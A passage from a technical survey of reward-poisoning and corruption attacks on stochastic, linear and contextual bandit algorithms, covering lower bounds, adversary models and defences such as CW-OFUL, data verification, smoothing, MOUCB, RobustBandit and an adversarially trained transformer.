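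The rewards in the proof have no noise. If the rewards were clicks, the adversary could get the same effect by deleting two thirds of B's clicks at random. As printed, the proof also gives article B a different feature vector in each world, which a learner would notice. He et al. avoid this by keeping the vectors the same across worlds and changing the true parameter.

The result also extends to d features. If an algorithm's expected regret on clean data is at most R in every problem, a corruption level of order R/d is enough to make its expected regret proportional to T in some problem. The algorithm now divides its 8R trials among d − 1 inferior arms, so at least one of them gets no more than 8R/(d − 1) on average. The adversary makes that arm secretly the best. With ten features, a million rounds and R = 10,000, a corruption level of about 4,400 causes regret of about 123,000 with probability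 at least 1/2.

CW-OFUL reaches this limit. With an assumed corruption level of R/d, its regret on clean data is of order R, and it withstands corruption up to R/d. He et al. conclude that no algorithm with the same worst-case regret on clean data can withstand substantially more. An algorithm with the best possible regret on clean data, of order $d\sqrt T$, can therefore withstand corruption of order $\sqrt T$.

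This also answers a question that Bogunovic and colleagues left open. When C is unknown, Robust Phased Elimination has an extra C² term in its regret, which dominates once C exceeds about $T^{1/4}$. They didn't know how much of this extra regret an algorithm could avoid when C is between $T^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt T$ (about 32 to 1,000 for a million rounds). Throughout that range, CW-OFUL has the same order of regret as it has without corruption.

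### How attacks and defences fit together

For every algorithm with sublinear regret, the attack results show that there is a sublinear budget that can defeat it. The defence results with known C show that, up to logarithmic factors, there is also an algorithm that withstands any given sublinear budget. These results don't conflict, because the attacker picks a budget after the algorithm is fixed, whereas the designer in the defence results sets the algorithm after the budget is known.

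Assuming a higher corruption level makes CW-OFUL harder to attack because the algorithm spends longer trying arms that look bad, and the attacker has to falsify the result of each of those trials. On clean data, these extra trials only add to the algorithm's regret.

The amount of corruption an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Spoiling a site's results only requires hiding the best arm, which can take as little as order R/d. Imposing a particular target requires suppressing every arm better than the target, which takes order R by the general attack argument. For CW-OFUL with ten features, a million rounds and an assumed corruption level of 1,000, these amounts are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This comparison is inferred from the two arguments, and no paper proves it for CW-OFUL.

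Extending the result to algorithms with logarithmic regret is also an inference. The theorem of Bogunovic and colleagues concerns guarantees that hold for all problems, which can't be better than order $\sqrt T$. But their proof uses the algorithm's regret only in the clean world, where the gap between the articles is 1/8. A logarithmic amount of corruption should therefore be enough to defeat an algorithm with logarithmic regret in that world. In a million clean rounds, UCB with σ = 0.1 shows article B about 80 times and has a regret of 10. In the attacked world, an adversary can hide which article is better for all million rounds by changing the rewards by a total of 20, and UCB's regret is nearly 125,000.

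OFUL has the same weakness. In an easy problem like this one, it stops pulling the inferior arm early, and the corruption an attack requires grows only with the number of times OFUL pulls that arm. Its worst-case regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$ therefore does not imply that it can withstand corruption of order $\sqrt T$.

Conversely, an algorithm that withstands a corruption level of C in the attacked world must show article B more than 4C times in the clean world, since otherwise the adversary could hide the truth until the end. For C = 1,000, the algorithm must show B more than 4,000 times and lose more than 500, at least fifty times UCB's loss. CW-OFUL's loss is above this minimum, at roughly 4,000 per inferior arm.

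The two-world argument relies on arms that share no features, so showing A reveals nothing about B. It fails when contexts vary enough for the greedy algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues to work. The adversary can still force a loss of order C on any algorithm by setting the expected rewards to zero for the first C rounds.

The adversary in the two-world argument must also know when the algorithm will show B. If the adversary had to commit beforehand and the algorithm chose at random, the adversary would have to prepare a change of 1/4 in every round, or T/4 in total. This is why BARBAR can achieve nearly logarithmic clean regret and still tolerate an unknown C.

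### Who moves first, and what C counts

When Garcelon and colleagues remarked in 2020 that earlier defences assume an adversary who moves first, they were right about the bandit defences of the time, but the remark isn't true of all the later ones:

| Defence | When the adversary fixes the change | What counts towards C |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | Before the choice | Largest change prepared for any arm |
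| Zhao and colleagues | Before the choice, but knowing every arm's noise | Largest change prepared for any arm, rescaled |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | After seeing the arm and the noise | Change to the chosen arm's reward |
| He and colleagues | After seeing the arm and its reward | Change to the chosen arm's reward |

In the protocol of Zhao and colleagues, the adversary sees the chosen arm before it returns the reward, but it can only return the reward it had already prepared. The guarantees of Bogunovic's and He's groups cover the kind of adversary that most attack papers use.

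Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, claim a stronger result, sublinear regret under a "fully adaptive and omniscient attack" on rewards or contexts, without knowing the budget. Zhao and colleagues consider the proof flawed because it applies a bound on one quantity to another that may be larger. Even a correct proof could cover only a limited budget, since the two-world argument also applies to this algorithm.

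The two ways of counting can give very different totals. Suppose an algorithm chooses among ten arms uniformly at random for 1,000 rounds, and the adversary lowers one arm's reward by 0.5 in every round. Counting only changes to the chosen arm's reward gives a C of about 50. Counting the largest prepared change in each round gives 500, and this total is usually written $C_\infty$. C is never larger than $C_\infty$, so a bound in terms of C also holds with $C_\infty$ in its place.

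Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference between strong and weak adversaries can be described either by the order of moves or by how corruption is counted. A strong adversary can plan a change for each arm in advance, then make only the one planned for the chosen arm. Planning ahead doesn't weaken it if only that change counts toward the total corruption. If the largest planned change counts instead, the total can include changes the adversary never makes, as it does for a weak adversary.

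Other papers measure corruption with totals that depend on the horizon $T$, which can make their regret bounds look better than they are. One such total is $\sqrt{T\sum_t c_t^2}$, where $c_t$ is the change to the chosen arm's reward in round $t$. With 100 flipped clicks in a million rounds, $C$ is 100 but this total is 10,000. For ten features, a regret term of $\sqrt d$ times this total is about 32,000, while CW-OFUL's $dC$ term is 1,000. If every reward is instead off by 0.001, both totals are 1,000, and the $\sqrt d$ term is about 3,200, which is smaller than the $dC$ term of 10,000.

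### What a weak adversary costs

For a fixed set of arms, Liu and colleagues determine exactly how much the adversary's advantage is worth, up to logarithmic factors. The best possible regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC\quad\text{(strong)},\qquad d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C_\infty\quad\text{(weak)}.$$

Their algorithm closely resembles Robust Phased Elimination. The important change is that it draws an arm at random from the experimental design in every round, instead of playing each arm a planned number of times. Let p(a) be the probability of arm a and $G=\sum_a p(a)\,aa^\top$, with the probabilities chosen so that $\|b\|^2_{G^{-1}}\le d$ for every remaining arm b. In a phase of m rounds, a change of size c to the reward of arm a shifts the estimate for arm b by

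$$\frac{c\,b^\top G^{-1}a}{m},$$

which can be as large as cd/m. A strong adversary waits for the arm with the greatest effect. A weak adversary has to accept the average over the random draw, which is at most $c\sqrt d/m$.

A deterministic algorithm does no better against a weak adversary than against a strong one. Liu and colleagues prove that its regret is at least of order $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$ in the worst case, because the adversary can predict each choice and prepare a change for that arm alone. This applies to OFUL and CW-OFUL, which are deterministic except for ties. The randomised algorithm still needs an upper limit on $C$ or $C_\infty$ as an input, and its bound with $C_\infty$ is better only if $C_\infty < \sqrt d\,C$.

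In OFUL's own setting, where the arms change every round, the best rate against a weak adversary is unknown but lies between $d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ and CW-OFUL's $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$. He et al. point out that combining CW-OFUL with COBE, a method from *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieves the upper rate even when $C_\infty$ is unknown. The sudden collapse at $\sqrt T$ is therefore specific to strong adversaries.

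Some errors do little harm however large their total. Liu and colleagues consider a linear model that is wrong about each arm by at most a fraction ρ of that arm's gap to the best one. The total error over all rounds is then at most ρ times the regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret bound of $d\sqrt T+dC$ gives

$$\text{regret}\le d\sqrt T+d\rho\cdot\text{regret},$$

so with ρ = 1/(2d) the regret is at most $2d\sqrt T$. A specialised algorithm allows ρ of order $1/\sqrt d$, and above that level, apart from a logarithmic factor, sublinear regret is impossible in some problems. An attacker can't make use of such small errors, because a successful attack has to change which arm looks best.

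### When the true rewards also change

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary picks the true parameter and can change it every round. Regret is measured against the best single arm over the whole horizon. Corruption is still a separate problem, because a false reward can depend on the chosen arm in a way that no linear parameter reproduces.

Liu and colleagues matched the fixed-parameter rate against weak adversaries, but achieved only $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$ against strong ones. With ten features and a million rounds, that raises the term without $C$ from 10,000 to about 32,000. In October 2026, Di and Gu's *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* removed the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ and obtained $d\sqrt T+dC$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

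The difficulty arises because these algorithms usually weight each observation by one over the probability of choosing that arm, so a reward from an arm with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. A strong adversary can wait until the algorithm draws such an arm, then change the reward by 1 and shift the estimate by 1,000. Di and Gu give each arm a radius that never shrinks, and use the radii instead of the probabilities to limit how far one false reward can move the estimates. They also add a term to the rule that sets the probabilities to offset the remaining error.

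For K arms, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$. An infinite set of arms requires a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so no efficient algorithm with the same rate is known yet. The algorithm must also be given C. A fixed parameter is a special case of a changing one, so the two-world argument also applies here, and an algorithm that isn't given C has the same limit.

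## Checking, smoothing and tuning as defences

The two-world argument requires the learner to receive the same rewards in both worlds, so it does not apply when the learner can check some rewards independently. A restaurant review site might phone a few diners to ask what they thought, and a hospital might re-examine some patients. In the example where an attacker lowers article B's reward from 3/8 to 1/8, checking one reward for B is enough to show that B is the better article.

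### Checking a few rewards

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study this idea for bandits without contexts and with rewards in a fixed range. They prove that a strong adversary can force regret proportional to T on any algorithm whose regret without an attack is of order log T, by changing the rewards by an expected total of order log T. The fixed range matters because Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB may need to report rewards far below zero.

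The Secure-UCB defence works much like UCB but can check a round to obtain its genuine reward. It brings regret back to order log T under any attack, however large, and the expected number of checks is also of order log T.

A cruder plan shows why so few checks can be enough. Suppose two articles have click rates of 60% and 50%. The site shows each of them n times, checks every one of those rewards, and then permanently keeps the article with the higher average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,040 checks per article put both averages within 0.05 of the true rates, except with probability one in a million. The site loses about 300 clicks by showing the worse article during the trial, and the attacker can't change the choice afterwards because the site has stopped learning. An attack that hid the better article for a million rounds would lose the site 100,000 clicks, so checking is worthwhile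 if the site values the effort of each check at less than about 16 clicks. For a billion rounds and a failure probability of one in a billion, the site needs about 4,400 checks per article.

OFUL can use checks in a similar way, although this is an inference from its regret proof and not a published theorem. Suppose every inferior arm is worse than the best by at least Δ. The algorithm asks for a check whenever the uncertainty of the chosen arm exceeds a threshold just below $\Delta/(2\sqrt\beta)$, and it learns only from checked rewards. In a round without a check, the loss is at most $2\sqrt\beta$ times the uncertainty. That is less than Δ, so the algorithm must have chosen the best arm. The squared uncertainties in the checked rounds add up to at most about $2d\log T$, which limits the number of checks to

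$$\frac{8d\beta\log T}{\Delta^2},$$

or order $d^2(\log T)^2/\Delta^2$. With ten features and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 before constants and logarithms, which are large. The site would also have to know Δ, or guess it.

A check helps only if it obtains the true reward through a channel the attacker doesn't control. It also has to cover the part of the record the attacker changed. If malware has rewritten a reader's browsing history, or an attacker has swapped the article, the click is still genuine, so checking the click won't reveal the attack. The site would have to confirm the reader's real browsing history and which article she saw.

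### Finding an attack in the log

Without checks, a site can only look for signs of tampering in its own data. The simplest test is whether each reward lies in the permitted range. This test alone would stop several published attacks in their original form, including those that use a reward of −7 or 38. Ding and colleagues assume that an attacker will stay within the range to avoid detection, and they also require altered contexts to have a permitted length.

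The next test checks whether an arm's rewards look the same over time. It would catch the attack by Xu and colleagues that replaces all early rewards with zeros. In their simulation, the better arm gets about 17 zeros in a row. If its rewards were clicks with a rate of 90%, that would happen by chance about once in $10^{17}$ cases. Two-stage attacks, and attacks whose falsified rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, should also cause some detectable change over time. But real click rates change as news gets old, so a sensitive test will raise false alarms.

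Some attacks are undetectable from the log alone. If an attacker deletes a third of the clicks on a 60% article at random, from the first round to the last, the records have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest 40% article. Only outside information can reveal the deletions. Each of the article's records has a 0.2 probability of being a deleted click, so checking 20 of them at random against outside information finds at least one deletion in about 99% of cases. The sample must be drawn from that article's records, because the algorithm has stopped showing the article and a sample from the whole log would contain hardly any of them.

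The attack papers mostly offer remarks about detection. Ma and colleagues suggest looking for side effects on other readers, Garcelon and colleagues expect drifting rewards to be noticed, and Wang, Xu and Wang mention tests for sudden changes. These remarks don't establish how often a detector would catch an attack on a working system or flag clean data by mistake.

### Random picks that never stop

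Zuo proposes a defence that needs neither checks nor a known corruption level, but gives up sublinear regret. Since every low-regret algorithm can fall to some attack with a sublinear budget, Zuo uses a different standard. The algorithm should collect at least a fixed share of the best possible reward:

$$\text{reward collected}\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,T\mu^* - o(T),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's expected reward and the reward collected means the genuine one. The factor 1 − ε is called the competitive ratio.

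In every round, the algorithm, smoothed myopic response, plays each arm except the one with the best average with probability ρ = ε/K, and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. It has no exploration bonus and, unlike the usual form of ε-greedy, never reduces its share of random picks. Zuo proves that if genuine and falsified rewards are between 0 and 1 and T is large enough, the algorithm reaches the ratio 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − 1/T against any strong adversary with a sublinear budget.

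The random picks keep bringing in rewards from an arm that the attacker has made look bad. To hide an arm that leads by Δ, the attacker has to keep its average down by about Δ, and a budget of C can do this only for about C/Δ trials. At a rate of ρ, those trials take C/(ρΔ) rounds, each of which loses Δ. The attack therefore costs the site about

$$\frac{C}{\rho}=\frac{CK}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ten arms, ε = 0.05 and C = 1,000, that is 200,000. If the best article has a click rate of 80% and the next best 30%, the site goes about 400,000 rounds without showing the best article. Over a million rounds this is a severe loss, although it is included in the theorem's o(T) term. Over a hundred million rounds it is 0.25% of the clicks the best article would get, and the continuing loss from the random picks matters more.

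Smoothing involves the same trade-off as the two-world argument. Its clean regret can be as high as R = εT, and it keeps the damage from an attack well below T as long as C is well below εT/K, which is R/K. It tolerates much more corruption than CW-OFUL does at its usual setting, but its regret grows in proportion to T even when nobody attacks.

Zuo also proves that, for every algorithm, some sublinear attack holds the ratio at some constant below 1. A designer can make ε as small as desired, but has to fix it beforehand.

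A second version, quantal response, uses a model of imperfect human choice from behavioural economics. It divides each arm's average by the best average and plays an arm with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times this ratio. Arms that look nearly as good as the best therefore get more trials than arms that look much worse. With two arms and λ = 5, the algorithm plays an arm at half the best average in 7.6% of rounds and an arm at zero in 0.7%. The guarantee has the same form as for smoothed myopic response. An attacker who can push an arm's average to zero gains more from each false reward here, since the arm then receives far fewer true ones.

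The test had two arms with click rates of 50% and 20%, 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000. The attacker turned every click on the better arm into a non-click until the budget ran out. Algorithms that explored more found the better arm sooner but lost more afterwards. By a rough calculation, the better arm's recorded click rate passes 20% after about 3,300 trials. These take 33,000 rounds at ρ = 0.1 and would take 167,000 at ρ = 0.02, which is longer than the experiment. Neither theorem covers bandits with contexts.

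### A limit on the number of swaps

Some defences instead use a known limit on the attack to keep regret low. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, defend UCB without contexts against an attacker who swaps the chosen arm for another. The designer must know an upper limit A on the number of rounds with a swap.

A swapped round still produces a genuine reward, but from the wrong arm. Apart from noise, one swap can therefore shift the sum of an arm's rewards by at most D, the difference between the expected rewards of the best and worst arms. After N trials of an arm, A swaps can shift its average by at most AD/N. If the algorithm knew D, it could add AD/N to each arm's index.

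It has to estimate D from data that may themselves be false. The algorithm, maximum offset UCB or MOUCB, first plays every arm 2A times. Even if the attacker spends all A swaps on one arm, at least half of that arm's trials are then genuine, so the apparent difference between the best and worst arms can't shrink by more than half. Doubling the largest apparent difference, with margins for noise, gives a safe upper limit on D. The index for arm a becomes

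$$\hat\mu_a+m(N_a)+\frac{2A}{N_a}\max_{i,j}\big\{\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j+m(N_i)+m(N_j)\big\},\qquad m(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2K}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2N^2}{3\delta}} .$$

The margin m(N) contains the number of arms K because the records of one arm may mix rewards from all of them.

For a fixed set of arms, MOUCB has regret of order max(log T, A) with probability at least 1 − δ, if the attacker makes at most A swaps and the horizon is at least 2AK. An attack with log T swaps, which is enough to take control of UCB, does not change the order of MOUCB's regret.

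Liu and Lai tested MOUCB over ten million rounds with σ = 0.1 and ten arms, whose expected rewards ran from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The attacker could make 2,000 swaps, and the algorithm allowed for 3,000. Even when the attacker knew the expected rewards and always swapped in the worst arm, MOUCB chose the best arm almost as often as UCB did without an attack. Unusually for this field, the theorem's constants are small enough to give a useful bound. It limits the regret to about 68,000, while the maximum possible regret is nine million.

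That comparison doesn't show how much regret MOUCB adds on clean data. Its opening phase lasts 60,000 rounds and incurs a regret of 27,000 whether or not anyone attacks, while UCB's regret would be only about 40 over the whole clean run. The comparison counts choices of the best arm over ten million rounds, so those 60,000 rounds barely affect the result.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, CW-OFUL's corruption level C is at most the number of swaps, A, so it can be used instead of MOUCB, and it also works with contexts. For arms without shared features, its regret is of order $K\sqrt T+KA$. MOUCB is therefore preferable mainly in bandits without contexts where A is well below √T.

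### Learning how much corruption to expect

A site that doesn't know the corruption level could try several settings and keep the one that earns most. Ding and colleagues built RobustBandit on this idea. It starts from a LinUCB for a known limit C′ on the corruption, which widens the confidence radius to

$$\sqrt{\beta_t}+\gamma_tC',\qquad \gamma_t=\sqrt{\sum_{s<t}\|X_s\|^2_{V_s^{-1}}}.$$

The corruption can change rewards or contexts, and for contexts C adds up the changes to all arms' feature vectors. Feature vectors and the true parameter have length at most 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The regret is then of order $d(1+C+C')\sqrt T$. The factor $\gamma_t$, which is of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$, seems unnecessary. The projection argument for OFUL showed that the corruption moves the estimate by at most C in the norm that defines the ellipsoid, so adding C′ alone would be enough and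 would save a factor of √d.

For unknown C, RobustBandit uses two layers:

1. It divides the horizon into epochs of H rounds.
2. At the start of an epoch, EXP3 picks a value of C′ from the list 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about 2KT.
3. A fresh copy of the widened LinUCB runs for the epoch with this value and no earlier data.
4. The epoch's total reward goes back to EXP3, which becomes more likely to pick values that earned a lot.

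EXP3 suits the upper layer because an attack can make a value of C′ do well in one epoch and badly in the next. Restarting LinUCB also limits how long a false reward can do harm. With H of order $d\sqrt T$, the stated regret is of order

$$\sqrt d\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}C\,T^{1/4}.$$

With ten features and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 100,000 without corruption, and each unit of corruption adds about another 100,000. The bound exceeds the number of rounds at C = 9. Zhao and colleagues also dispute the proof.

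Ding and colleagues ran ten repetitions each on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. The experiments used a million rounds, 20 arms, ten features and C = 100, far beyond the range where the bound is informative. They describe two attacks, which acted only when the algorithm chose one of the ten best arms. One replaced rewards with noise, as Garcelon and colleagues do, and the other lowered rewards to just below those of the worst arm. RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm on all three data sets. Both attacks change rewards, so the experiments don't test the claim about altered contexts.

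The upper layer probably learned little in these runs. The reported settings imply epochs of about 22,000 rounds, so EXP3 had only about 45 epochs in which to compare 28 values of C′. With that few epochs, the algorithm's formula for the share of random picks gives 100%, so EXP3 chooses C′ at random regardless of past results. (The theorem's formula uses the number of rounds instead of the number of epochs.) The gain over LinUCB may instead come from the large values of C′, which make LinUCB try arms it would otherwise avoid, much as Zuo's random picks do.

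A variant that never restarts LinUCB and picks a new C′ in every round did much better than RobustBandit in all the tests, but it has no guarantee. Telikani and Gandomi's later attack on contexts succeeded against RobustBandit about half the time.

In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert choose among settings more carefully. Their method, COBE, runs copies of a robust algorithm, each set for a different corruption level, and discards a copy when the rewards show that its level is too low. With CW-OFUL as the robust algorithm, COBE has a bound of order $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$, which is far better than RobustBandit's but holds only against a weak adversary. A strong adversary can hide that a copy's level is too low, and by the two-world argument no way of choosing among copies can fully solve this problem.

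In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues present algorithms for bandits without contexts against a strong adversary, for known and unknown attack budgets. The budget adds to the regret in some of their bounds and multiplies it in others.

### A model trained against attackers

The defences so far are all rules that someone designed and analysed. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) instead train a neural network to resist poisoning. They start with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small transformer that takes the list of arms played and rewards received as input and predicts which arm is best. Its weights don't change while it plays, so everything it learns about a new problem comes from that list. False rewards in the list can therefore mislead it just as they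 mislead LinUCB.

In the adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, the model trains on 200 bandit problems at once, each with its own attacker. Each attacker learns a fixed amount to add to each arm's reward to minimise the genuine reward that the model collects. At the highest attack rate, these changes apply in a random 40% of rounds, and a penalty discourages a vector of changes longer than 3. Meanwhile, the model learns to identify the truly best arm from the falsified rewards. After 20 training rounds, Sasnauskas and colleagues test the model on attackers it did not face in training.

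In their linear-bandit test, each learned attacker had trained against one of the four algorithms, and every algorithm then faced all four attackers. The corruption-robust LinUCB is the widened version by Ding and colleagues for a known limit, which Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned to do better. Total regret, averaged over ten repetitions, was as follows:

| Algorithm | No attack | Random changes | Learned attackers |
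|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.5 | 5.2 | 34.8 to 37.7 |
| Corruption-robust LinUCB | 2.9 | 5.1 | 33.0 to 37.5 |
| DPT | 3.4 | 6.6 | 63.8 to 71.4 |
| AT-DPT | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The learned attacks increased LinUCB's regret about tenfold, and the wider confidence bounds hardly helped and probably couldn't have. An attacker who lowers one arm's reward by 3 in 40% of its trials shifts its average by 1.2, in a test where expected rewards are typically about 0.7 in size. More trials don't reduce this shift, because the attacker falsifies the same share of them. The guarantees for robust bandit algorithms concern corruption that grows more slowly than T.

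AT-DPT can do better because it was trained on many problems of the same kind and many attacks on them, so it can detect rewards that don't fit. Its regret was even slightly lower under the learned attacks than on clean data, though for three of the four attackers the margins of error overlap. If an attacker always lowers the best arm's rewards, a model trained on such attacks may use that pattern to identify the arm.

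The test was very small, with ten arms and only two features, so the model had just two unknown numbers to estimate. The arms' feature vectors were also the same in all the training and test problems. The results may not hold for a news site with changing articles and thousands of features.

Another test, without contexts, had five arms and 500 rounds. Against attackers with fixed changes, AT-DPT's regret was about 24 to 30, compared with 88 to 104 for UCB. This protection depends on the kind of attacker used in training. When the attacker was itself a transformer that reacted to the model's choices, the regret of a model trained only on fixed attacks rose from 23 to 88, close to UCB's 94. Training against reactive attackers lowered it to 37, but raised regret on clean data from about 14 to 21.

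Training also requires clean practice problems labelled with the best arm. When Sasnauskas and colleagues labelled the second-best arm as best in 30% of cases, regret under attack in the five-arm test rose from 24 to 41. They sketch why the method should approximate a sound way of reasoning about falsified data, but they don't prove that training achieves this, so there is no proven limit on the harm a new attack could do.
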